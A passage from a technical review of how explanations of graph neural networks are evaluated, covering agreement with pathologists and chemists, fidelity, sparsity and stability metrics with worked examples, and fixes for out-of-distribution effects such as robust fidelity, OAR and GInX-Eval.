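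The team scored an explainer by taking the 5 to 50 nuclei it ranked highest in each region and measuring each concept on them. For size, this gives a distribution of nuclear areas for each class. A concept's separability is the distance between two classes' distributions, so size has high separability if the chosen nuclei are much larger in malignant tissue than in benign tissue. For each pair of classes, the team then correlated the five separability scores with the pathologists' ranking. There are three pairs, so the correlations can sum to at most 3.

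| Explainer | Highest separability | Average separability | Agreement with pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| GraphLRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

The first two columns are also totals over the three pairs. GNNExplainer separated the classes best, but GraphGrad-CAM++, which uses gradients to find important nuclei, agreed best with the pathologists. The second result is weak because, with only five concepts, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the highest for any explainer and pair was 0.59. *Supplementary Material for Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* compares the explainers with what pathologists expect of each class, such as small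 nuclei in benign tissue and medium or large ones in malignant tissue. GNNExplainer did best in this comparison.

High separability doesn't show that the GNN relied on a concept, either. A rule that always picked the largest nuclei would probably separate benign from malignant tissue quite well without using the model.

### Chemists and molecules

Most studies with chemists, including the surveys described earlier, ask them to choose between finished explanations rather than mark atoms. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) asked 15 medicinal chemists 24 questions, such as which atoms cause a molecule's low solubility. The chemists agreed most on logD, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in fat than in water, and least on melting point, so expert judgement is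 a more consistent standard for some properties than for others.

In a more recent survey, reported in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) showed chemists nine explanations for each of 19 compounds and asked which best highlighted the atoms that make the compound more soluble in water. Every explanation highlighted about half the atoms, so size could not affect the choice. One control highlighted random atoms and another highlighted random chemical fragments. The random-fragment control matters because the team's own method, SEAL, always highlights whole fragments, and chemists might prefer whole fragments regardless of which ones are highlighted.

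SEAL received the most votes from the chemists for 14 of the 19 compounds. But SEAL is a GNN with built-in explanations, while the other methods were used to explain a different network. Even perfectly faithful explanations of two networks can differ, and the chemists may have preferred SEAL's because its network had learned better chemistry. The question they answered was also about solubility and didn't mention a model.

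Other researchers use substructures that experts have already linked to a property, as *Exploiting Latent Linearity in LLMs Improves Explainable Molecular Representation Learning* (2024) does for toxicity. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* compared eight explainers against such substructures on Mutag, a standard set of molecules labelled for mutagenicity. GradCAM matched the reference substructures best, with a score of 0.085, but came last on the benchmark's measure of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients came first on faithfulness, but its match score of 0.049 was barely above the 0.044 for random explanations. GNNExplainer scored 0.031, below random. Scores this low could mean that the explainers missed what the model used, or that the model used something other than the reference substructures.

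Some methods train on expert annotations. *Explainable Molecular Property Prediction* (2024) trains its explanations to match chemists' annotations, and a few annotated molecules improved explanation accuracy by up to 5%. High agreement with chemists is partly a result of this training, so it is weaker evidence than the same agreement from a method trained without their annotations. The same applies to the eBay hybrids.

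Researchers can also replace expert opinion with a physical measurement. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked highlighted atoms against 3D structures of drugs bound to proteins. In one protein family, up to 76% of the atoms that the explanation methods agreed on lay within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket. This check avoids disagreements between chemists, but it still compares the explanation with how the drug binds, and the model may have learned something else.

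### Should experts be the standard at all?

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that researchers should not treat human annotations as the correct answer. They discuss text models, but the argument applies equally to graphs. Neural networks often rely on correlations that no person would use, so a faithful explanation, such as the carbon–chlorine bond shown to the chemist, can match the annotations poorly. A poor match therefore can't show that an explanation is wrong.

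They illustrate this with a reading test in which a model sees a passage, a question and several possible answers. Their model was 65.7% accurate. When they deleted the questions, the model still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. People would normally mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of many of these answers would give the question little weight.

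Ju and colleagues concede that many explanation methods don't use human annotations, so any resemblance between their output and those annotations may come from the model's own reasoning. The eBay study shows why this inference is risky. Edge betweenness didn't use the experts' scores either, and its resemblance to them can't have come from the model.

A better test is to change the model and see whether the explanations' agreement with experts changes too. Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, came close to this with a model that reads molecules as text. They corrupted more and more of the training labels but kept the same five explanation methods. As the model became less accurate, the highlighted features became less chemically relevant and the methods agreed less with one another, with agreement falling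 much more sharply at an accuracy of around 0.65. Corrupting the labels would not change edge betweenness, so these explanations must depend at least partly on what the model learned. The change in chemical relevance, rather than its level, is therefore some evidence for faithfulness.

The usual reply to *Logic Traps* is that annotations measure plausibility, which is worth knowing in its own right. Musiał and colleagues surveyed chemists because explanations can do well on automatic metrics and still be useless to an expert. *Influence of molecular structures on graph neural network explainers' performance* (Stols, 2024) describes BAGEL, a benchmark that scores overlap with human explanations as plausibility and measures faithfulness separately. In *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish the patterns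 a model is sensitive to from the patterns that decide the task, which are the ones experts mark.

This reply is sound as long as researchers don't present the score as evidence about the model. For an eBay investigator who wants to know where to look first, agreement with experienced colleagues may be enough, and edge betweenness provides it with little computation. Someone auditing why the GNN flagged a customer needs more, because edge betweenness would have highlighted the same links even if the GNN had cleared the customer.

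## What do the automatic metrics compute?

Most automatic metrics depend on the model's output, whereas experts' marks do not. To compute them, a program edits the graph, reruns the GNN and records how much the prediction changes. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) tabulates the measures used in 19 earlier papers on explaining GNNs, with no column for human judgement. Sixteen papers use a score of this kind, ten measure the explanation's size, and three check whether the explanation stays stable under small changes to the graph.

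One invented example can illustrate all the main formulas. A GNN predicts that a molecule with ten bonds is toxic, with a probability of 0.90. Two explainers highlight different bonds:

| Explanation | Bonds | Probability from these bonds alone | Probability after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

In their probability versions, which Yuan and colleagues set out in their survey, the two fidelity scores are:

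Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S)

Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S alone)

G is the full graph, S is the explanatory subgraph, and p is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Researchers average both scores over many graphs.

Explanation A has a Fidelity+ of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and a Fidelity− of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. For B, the scores are 0.35 and 0.00. Both metrics measure aspects of faithfulness. Fidelity+ measures necessity, which is how much the prediction depends on the explanation's bonds, and higher is better. Fidelity− measures sufficiency, which is how close those bonds come to being enough on their own, and lower is better. A therefore scores better on necessity, and B on sufficiency.

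The metrics' names vary between papers. *PROVEX* (2025), which explains alerts about cyberattacks, uses the same two formulas but calls them comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a low "sufficiency" is good there. Proszewska and Siddharth give "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) at one point describes Fidelity+ as a measure of how well the subgraph preserves the prediction, which normally describes Fidelity−. Readers need to check which edges each paper removed before comparing results tables.

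Fidelity− can also be negative. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on graphs made from Twitter posts, SubgraphX averaged −0.11, so the model was more confident with the subgraph than with the whole graph. The rest of the graph presumably contained evidence against the prediction. Because lower is better, a negative score ranks above a score of zero, where the subgraph reproduces the model's confidence exactly, even though someone who saw only the subgraph would overestimate that confidence. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses the absolute difference instead, so raising the model's confidence also counts against an explanation.

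### Counting changed predictions

The accuracy versions use only the predicted class, not its probability. If the cut-off for toxicity is 0.5, removing A changes the prediction, so A's Fidelity+ is 1. Removing B leaves the prediction unchanged, so B's Fidelity+ is 0. If the model had given 0.49 instead of 0.55 after B was removed, B would also have scored 1.

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, point out that users may want to explain either the model or the phenomenon it predicts. *GraphFramEx* scores explanations of the model by comparing each new prediction with the model's original one, and explanations of the phenomenon by comparing each new prediction with the true label. The two scores are the same if the original prediction was correct.

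When a prediction is wrong, small differences between formulas can change the explanation's score. In eBay's false alarm, a shipping address led the model to flag a genuine purchase. Suppose removing the address corrects the prediction. Amara and colleagues' Fidelity+ gives the explanation a 1 under either comparison, because it takes the absolute value of the change in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' formula has no absolute value, so if it uses the true label, the explanation scores −1 and lowers the explainer's average, even though it faithfully explains the mistake.

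Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, use names from causal inference for a similar count. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation is kept. Their harmonic mean is:

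F_NS = 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS)

A counts as both necessary and sufficient, while B counts only as sufficient.

Amara and colleagues combine the two fidelity scores in much the same way. Their characterization score, with weights w₊ and w₋ that add up to 1, is:

characterization = 1 / ( w₊ / Fidelity+ + w₋ / (1 − Fidelity−) )

With equal weights, A scores 0.72 and B about 0.52. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so B's perfect sufficiency can't make up for its weak necessity. B overtakes A only if sufficiency gets more than about 91% of the weight. Subtracting Fidelity− from Fidelity+, as the multi-agent paper does, gives 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B.

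If Amara and colleagues' score uses equal weights and counts changes in the model's own prediction, it is identical to F_NS. Fidelity+ then equals PN and 1 − Fidelity− equals PS, so papers that seem to use different metrics may be reporting the same one.

F_NS also doesn't show whether the same explanations are both necessary and sufficient. If an explainer's PN and PS are both 50%, half of its explanations might be both necessary and sufficient, or none might be. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) avoids this problem by taking the harmonic mean for each explanation separately.

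One of Tan and colleagues' F_NS values appears to be wrong. For GNNExplainer's selection of important paper features in the CiteSeer citation network, they report a PN of 71.64%, a PS of 99.50% and an F_NS of 72.79%, but the formula gives an F_NS of 83.30%. That is close to the 83.60% for their own explainer, CF².

### Why necessity and sufficiency come apart

Suppose a molecule contains two nitro groups, and the model predicts toxicity if it finds at least one. An explanation that highlights one group is sufficient but not necessary, because the other group supports the same prediction. An explanation that highlights one bond from each group can be necessary but not sufficient, because removing both bonds breaks both groups and changes the prediction, but the two bonds on their own don't produce it. To be both necessary and sufficient, an explanation has to contain one whole group and at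 least one bond from the other, although one group would be enough for a chemist to understand the prediction.

In the same way, B's five bonds reproduce the prediction exactly, but the other five still give a probability of 0.55. Amara and colleagues note that redundancy also means a prediction can have several sufficient explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that on some tasks, a minimal subgraph that is enough to identify the class can have a faithfulness score of zero. This happens because faithfulness in this sense requires necessity, so a faithful explanation has to include every possible cause of the prediction.

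In practice, too, explanations often have one of the two properties without the other. Amara and colleagues tested 12 methods on ten real datasets, and most had a Fidelity− close to 0. Only three exceeded a Fidelity+ of 0.6 in any of the four settings. One of the three, called Distance, simply ranks edges by how close they are to the node being explained.

An explainer tends to do well on the property it optimises. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, while CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes it. Tan and colleagues compared them on molecules in which nitrobenzene (a nitro group attached to a benzene ring) determines the label. GNNExplainer scored 72% on PN and 97% on PS, while CF-GNNExplainer scored 96% on PN and 7% on PS. CF² optimises both properties and had the highest F_NS in all six of their comparisons. This shows that the optimisation worked,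 but F_NS is too close to CF²'s objective to be a neutral test of the other explainers.

A gap can also have causes other than redundancy. BA-2Motifs is a set of artificial graphs that each contain one motif, either a "house" or a five-node cycle. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, PGExplainer had the best Fidelity− on this dataset (0.02), but its Fidelity+ was 0.11, far below the 0.49 for random edges. A second copy of the motif can't be the reason, because each graph has only one. The model may predict one class by default when it finds no motif, in which case removing that class's motif changes nothing. Alternatively, the edited graphs may be so unlike the training data that the outputs mean little.

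### Size, and the problem of the whole graph

Highlighting the entire input is the easiest way to get a perfect Fidelity−, because the explanation is then identical to the input and the model's output can't change. Tan and colleagues give this as an extreme case of an explanation that is sufficient but uninformative.

Adding Fidelity+ doesn't solve the problem, because removing the whole graph can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the model gives an empty graph a 0.10 probability of being toxic:

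| Metric | Better | A | B | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | Higher | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Fidelity− | Lower | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Characterization score | Higher | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Necessary (counts towards PN) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficient (counts towards PS) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparsity | Higher | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

An explanation that includes the whole graph gets the best characterization score, and its uselessness is visible only in its sparsity. Padding an explanation with less than the whole graph can also raise the score. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that fidelity can favour redundant explanations, and relies mainly on human annotations to evaluate its method for removing noise from explanations.

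Sparsity is the share of the graph left out of the explanation:

sparsity = 1 − (edges in S / edges in G)

Sparsity measures brevity, which may make an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. An explanation consisting of a single bond that the model ignores would have a sparsity of 0.9, higher than A or B. Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their framework because a very short explanation may omit something important.

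Yuan and colleagues instead use sparsity to make comparisons fair, comparing fidelity scores only between explanations of equal sparsity. This is still common practice. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does the same, and uses the scores to compare explainers rather than to measure directly whether an explanation is correct in meaning. A and B differ in sparsity, so a fair test would cut B to its three highest-ranked bonds, or extend A to five, and run the model again.

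Explanations with the same sparsity can differ in size across graphs. At a sparsity of 0.7, an explanation keeps three edges of a ten-edge graph but 300 of a 1,000-edge graph. Amara and colleagues therefore keep a fixed number of edges, usually ten, because people can take in only a limited number.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey*, raise a related objection. Cutting half the edges might make no difference to a node with many neighbours but change the prediction for a node with few. They reverse the procedure by fixing how well the explanation must reproduce the prediction, then finding the highest sparsity that achieves it. Their measure of reproduction, explanation confidence, is:

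explanation confidence = 1 − |p(G) − p(S alone)| / p(G)

A scores 0.89 and B scores 1. Dividing by p(G) makes high-confidence and low-confidence predictions easier to compare. The score can fall below 0 when there are three or more classes, although the survey states that it always lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the probability rises from 0.4 on the full graph to 0.9 on the subgraph, the score is −0.25.

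### When every explainer gets full marks

A metric is saturated when many explanations reach its best possible score and it can't distinguish between them. The accuracy-based versions saturate easily. A and B both have a perfect accuracy-based Fidelity−, and so would a subgraph that gave a probability of 0.51. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Tree-Cycles, an artificial dataset, all four explainers had a PN of 100%. Their PS ranged from 30% to 82%, so the F_NS ranking depended entirely on PS.

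Su, Duta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, address this with generalized fidelity. (In a hypergraph, one edge can join any number of nodes.) They compare the full set of class probabilities before and after the edit:

generalized Fidelity− = average of s( probabilities from S alone, probabilities from G )

Generalized Fidelity+ uses the graph without S in place of S alone. The function s can be any suitable measure of difference. One option is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, this is simply the absolute change in probability, or 0.10 for A and 0 for B. Another is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

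KL(p, q) = Σ p(c) × log( p(c) / q(c) )

The sum is over the classes c. A's KL divergence is 0.04 and B's is 0. If s only checks whether the predicted class has changed, the result is the ordinary accuracy version.

The choice of s can affect the ranking. On one of Su and colleagues' artificial datasets, the explanations from an explainer called HyperEX had an average size of 0.0, so almost all of them were empty. Those from a simple gradient method averaged 8.3 links between nodes and edges. The gradient method was better on accuracy (0.29 against 0.35), but HyperEX was better on KL divergence (0.64 against 1.21); lower is better for both. KL divergence is very high when a subgraph makes the model confident in a class that it had given a very low probability. Empty subgraphs probably avoided that penalty by producing less confident predictions.

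Cross-entropy, which the team also proposes, has a different problem. It can score a subgraph that exaggerates the original prediction better than one that reproduces it exactly. The team's formula gives a negative number, but their tables report it as a positive one, where lower is better. On that scale, B, which reproduces the probabilities exactly, scores 0.33, while a subgraph that raised the probability of toxicity from 0.90 to 1 would score 0.11.

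A more sensitive formula can't help if the test is too easy. On a hypergraph version of the Cora citation network, even random explanations had a generalized Fidelity− of only 0.01 with either KL divergence or total variation. Su and colleagues explain that a paper's own features are often enough to predict its topic. The random explanations also kept 90% of the links on average, so they were nearly the whole graph.

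### What it means to remove an edge

The formulas also assume that everyone removes edges in the same way. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows at least two ways to do it. Suppose a node receives messages of 3, 6 and 9 from its neighbours and averages them to 6. Deleting the edge that carries the 9 leaves two messages, with an average of 4.5. Keeping the edge but setting its message to zero leaves three messages, with an average of 3. In a network that sums messages instead, both methods give the same total, 9.

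The team tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and model in which the two removal methods can give different results. For each method, they built a ranking of edges with Integrated Gradients, which scores edges by adding up the model's gradients as the edges go from absent to fully present. In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking had the higher deletion score under the removal method used to build it. An evaluator's choice of removal method can therefore favour explainers that use the same method internally.

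The result also depends on which output is measured. The same study measured changes in both the probability and the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If removing an edge lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, Fidelity+ is only 0.009, but in a two-class model the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. For GNNExplainer's rankings on BA-2Motifs, silencing the messages gave a higher score than deleting the edges when the study measured the logit, but a lower one when it measured the probability. The team recommends that papers state how they removed edges, which output they measured and for which class, and whether they removed both directions of an undirected edge together.

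### Unfaithfulness and stability

Fidelity− tests an explanation on one graph. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, also test it on slightly altered copies, for example with a few edges rewired. Their unfaithfulness score is:

unfaithfulness = average over copies G′ of ‖ f(G′) − f(G′ restricted to S) ‖

Here f gives the probabilities of all the classes, the double bars denote the Euclidean distance between two vectors, and the average includes the original graph. Lower values are better.

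On the original molecule, A's distance is 0.14 and B's is 0. Suppose the model gives an altered copy a probability of 0.88, while A's bonds give 0.79 and B's give 0.60. The averages are then 0.13 for A and 0.20 for B, so B scores worse than A despite its perfect score on the original. The whole graph still scores a perfect 0. On nine real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that random explanations, particularly random edges, sometimes matched or beat established explainers on this measure.

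Other papers use the same name for a simpler formula. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* defines unfaithfulness as 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the original probabilities and those from the explanation. This formula uses no altered copies and gives 0.04 for A and 0 for B.

Stability measures how much the explanation changes when the graph changes slightly but the prediction doesn't. One way to compute it is to divide the number of elements the two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Suppose a small change to the molecule makes the first explainer replace one of A's three bonds. The old and new explanations share two bonds out of four, so the overlap is 0.50. If the second explainer replaces one of B's five bonds, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Proszewska and Siddharth measure this overlap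 on nodes and call it robustness. They also measure the agreement between two runs of the same explainer on an unchanged graph, which they call consistency, and find it low for all the interpretable models they tested, especially on real data.

Stability measures how consistent an explainer is, so a stable explainer can still be wrong. When Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on one artificial dataset, the most stable, DeepLift, was the worst at finding the planted motif, and the least stable, GNN-LRP, was the best. An unstable explanation isn't necessarily wrong. If a molecule has two nitro groups, an explainer may highlight one before a small change and the other afterwards, and both explanations may be sufficient.

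### What none of these formulas measure

Suppose A's three bonds are scattered across the molecule, while B's five form a recognisable chemical group. A chemist would probably find B much easier to understand, but the scores for A and B don't change if the model's outputs stay the same. Tan and colleagues explicitly allow unconnected explanations. Amara and colleagues report connectedness separately, and Su and colleagues discard any part of an explanation that isn't connected to the node being explained.

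The formulas also don't measure whether people are familiar with what an explanation highlights. Yuan and colleagues show a molecule that a model correctly predicted would pass from the blood into the brain, with a chain of carbon and nitrogen atoms highlighted. They concede that people without a chemistry background can't tell what the chain means. In a graph made from a negative review, the highlighted phrase was "has nothing fresh", which anyone can understand. Two such explanations could have the same fidelity scores.

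An explanation can also be faithful, connected and familiar but answer the wrong question. Suppose a fraud investigator asks why the model flagged one payment but cleared the customer's previous one, which used the same shipping address. The address may have a high Fidelity+ for the flagged payment, because removing it would lower the fraud score. But both payments share it, so by itself it can't explain why the model treated them differently. Fidelity+ compares the flagged payment with an edited copy of itself, not with the previous payment.

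## Why can removing edges give a misleading score?

A GNN is trained on whole graphs, so removing edges can produce a graph unlike any in its training data, known as an out-of-distribution input. The predicted probability may then fall because the graph differs from the training graphs, not because it has lost the evidence the model was using, which can make the fidelity score misleading. Several fixes reduce this problem, but each relies on its own assumption, and researchers have tested them almost entirely against planted motifs and other reference answers rather than human judgement.

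### A molecule with most of its bonds missing

Suppose a model trained on molecules with about 30 atoms has correctly learned that nitro groups make molecules mutagenic, and it gives one of these molecules a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. An explainer highlights the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of the nitro group. To compute Fidelity−, a program deletes everything else and runs the model on the remaining three atoms and two bonds. If the model classifies molecules by adding up their atoms' vectors, the total is now roughly a tenth of its usual size. The model wasn't trained on totals this small, so it could output almost anything. If it outputs 0.30, Fidelity− is 0.65, which wrongly indicates that the explanation is poor.

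Fidelity+ can also score a bad explanation too highly. Suppose another explainer highlights ten bonds in the carbon skeleton that the model doesn't use as evidence. Removing them leaves the nitro group intact but breaks the molecule into pieces. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.45 because the model wasn't trained on fragmented molecules, the explanation gets a Fidelity+ of 0.50.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, compared the correct explanation of a MUTAG molecule with a decoy that differed from it by ten edges. Keeping only the correct explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.627, while keeping only the decoy raised it by 0.030. Removing the decoy also lowered the probability more than removing the correct explanation did (0.697 against 0.619), so the decoy did better on both fidelity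 scores.

The model can mistake a toxic fragment for a harmless one, or the reverse. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, compared a model's internal vectors for whole molecules and for explanations. The vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the model classified these explanations as non-toxic although they were valid toxic fragments. Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, describe the opposite error. In their example, a molecule is mutagenic because of an amino group, but the model still predicted "mutagenic" when it was given only a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment. That fragment would therefore get a good Fidelity− score.

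These outputs show how the model handles broken molecules, but a chemist wants to know how it handled the intact molecule.

### Removing a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues' repair, robust fidelity, makes much smaller edits and averages over many of them:

robust Fidelity+ = p(G) − average of p( G without a random share α₁ of S )

robust Fidelity− = p(G) − average of p( S plus a random share α₂ of the other edges )

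Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. The team used 0.1 and 0.9, so robust Fidelity+ removes about a tenth of the explanation, and robust Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and about nine tenths of everything else. They averaged 50 random edits per graph. For the MUTAG molecule, both robust scores favour the correct explanation:

| Score | Better | Correct explanation | Decoy |
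|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | Higher | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| Fidelity− | Lower | 0.627 | −0.030 |
| Robust Fidelity+ | Higher | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Robust Fidelity− | Lower | 0.303 | 0.352 |

The differences are small, partly because the edits are small. If an explanation has only two edges and each has a 10% chance of removal, 81% of the edited graphs are identical to the original.

To test the scores more widely, the team started from reference explanations and damaged them by known amounts. They removed between 0% and 90% of the correct edges, added between 0% and 90% of the other edges, and counted how many edges separated the result from the reference. They then computed the rank correlation between this distance and each score. A perfect metric would get −1 for Fidelity+, which should fall as the damage grows, and 1 for Fidelity−, which should rise. The test covered two standard GNN designs,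 GCN and GIN:

| Model and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
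| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Robust fidelity is nearly perfect in seven of the eight rows, but almost exactly backwards for GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset because its designers built it to classify whole graphs, not nodes. But its test accuracy there was 97%, higher than GCN's 94%. Perhaps GIN didn't rely on the planted grid, in which case the scores could be right and the reference wrong.

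The test is also fairly easy. It averages the scores over many randomly damaged explanations and correlates only six levels of edge removal at a time, so a metric gets a perfect correlation if its average moves steadily in the right direction. Real explainers make systematic mistakes, and telling two explainers apart may be harder.

The main objection to robust fidelity is that someone has to choose α₁ and α₂. On Tree-Cycles, worse explanations tended to get higher robust Fidelity+ scores once α₁ exceeded 0.2. A researcher would need a reference explanation to notice this and choose a smaller value. The number of random edits matters less, since average scores were stable from 10 edits upwards. Averaging increased the running time for GCN on MUTAG from 57 to 302 seconds. The team acknowledges that robust fidelity still gives its best scores to an explanation that includes the whole graph.

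### Disturbing the rest of the graph

Fang and colleagues' metric, OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR), tests only whether the explanation is sufficient. It keeps the explanation fixed, randomly deletes some of the other edges, and checks whether the prediction changes. If the explanation contains what the model used, these deletions should make little difference.

Even a single deletion can produce an impossible molecule, so OAR gives less weight to unlikely graphs. Before the evaluation, a second neural network, a variational graph autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct graphs from the dataset. It reconstructs unfamiliar graphs badly, so OAR weights each edited graph by the inverse of its reconstruction error L:

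OAR = Σ wᵢ × p(edited graph i), where wᵢ = (1/Lᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ)

Suppose three edited molecules get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with reconstruction errors of 1, 1 and 4. The plain average is 0.67, but the third molecule's higher error reduces its weight to a ninth of the total, so the OAR score is 0.79. The weights always add up to 1, so weighting doesn't correct the score if every edited graph is equally strange.

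The team also considered using a generative model to build a plausible new graph around the explanation. In their data, every molecule that contains chlorine also contains an amino group. A generative model would therefore tend to add an amino group to a carbon–chlorine fragment, and the fragment would get credit for a prediction that the amino group caused.

To compare the metrics, the team ranked six explainers by recall, the share of reference edges that each one found. They then checked how often each metric put a pair of explainers in the same order as recall did. Chance would give 0.5:

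| Dataset | Keeping only the explanation | Generative metric (DSE) | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (artificial) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (artificial) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp (handwritten digits) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Six explainers make only 15 pairs, so each pair accounts for about 0.07 of the score. The paper's recall ranking for the digits also has two explainers swapped. When the ranking is corrected using the average scores, OAR agrees with it on 13 of the 15 pairs and SimOAR on all 15. Both are still far ahead of the other metrics.

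SimOAR, a simpler version without the autoencoder, deletes a small, fixed share of the graph's edges, always outside the explanation, and takes a plain average. This is almost the same fix as robust Fidelity−, which a different team proposed.

OAR requires users to trust a second neural network when evaluating an explanation of the first. Fang and colleagues accept this concern and recommend SimOAR, which doesn't need the second network but agrees slightly less with recall. SimOAR is also faster, taking 0.96 milliseconds per graph on the mutagenicity data against 1.78 for OAR, although keeping only the explanation took 0.13. Neither version penalises large explanations, and one that covers nearly the whole graph leaves almost nothing to disturb.

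### Retraining the model on edited graphs

If edited graphs confuse a model because it has never seen any, another solution is to train it on them. GInX-Eval ranks the edges of every graph by the explainer's weights and removes the top 10% from both the training and test graphs. It then continues training the model on the edited graphs and measures its accuracy on the edited test set. The procedure repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on:

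GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top share t and retraining

A high GInX score means the removed edges carried information that the model couldn't recover from the rest of the graph. A companion score, EdgeRank, adds up the rises in GInX from one level to the next and gives more weight to early rises, so explainers that put the most informative edges first score higher.

Amara and colleagues validated the method on artificial graphs labelled by whether they contain planted houses or grids. They compared three made-up explainers: Truth ranks the planted edges first, Inverse ranks them last, and Random ranks edges at random. Without retraining, accuracy fell for all three. Inverse's first deletions remove nothing informative, so its fall in accuracy is clear evidence of the out-of-distribution problem. With retraining, accuracy fell sharply for Truth after the first 10% of edges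 were removed, began to fall for Random after 20%, and did not fall for Inverse.

On most of the six datasets in the full study, however, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones. Amara and colleagues suggest that removing just a few of a motif's edges may destroy its information. Scattered deletions can also damage several copies of a motif at once. Amara and colleagues also conclude that GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and two other explainers are no better than random. But the correct explanation often fails to beat random edges too, so this is weaker evidence against those explainers than it seems.

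A more basic objection is that the retrained model isn't the one being explained. The chemist's model relied on carbon–chlorine bonds, but many of the same molecules also contained nitro groups. If GInX-Eval removed every carbon–chlorine bond, the retrained model could learn to use the nitro groups and remain accurate. The explanation that highlighted chlorine would then get a poor score even though it was faithful to the original model.

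Amara and colleagues reply that retraining is necessary to separate lost information from unfamiliar input. They also acknowledge that correlated edges can hide one another's importance. They present GInX-Eval as a tool for checking explainers and reference answers, not as a routine metric. It needs ten rounds of retraining per explainer, which the team repeated with five random seeds. At the reported average of 67 seconds per round for GIN on MUTAG, those 50 rounds take nearly an hour.

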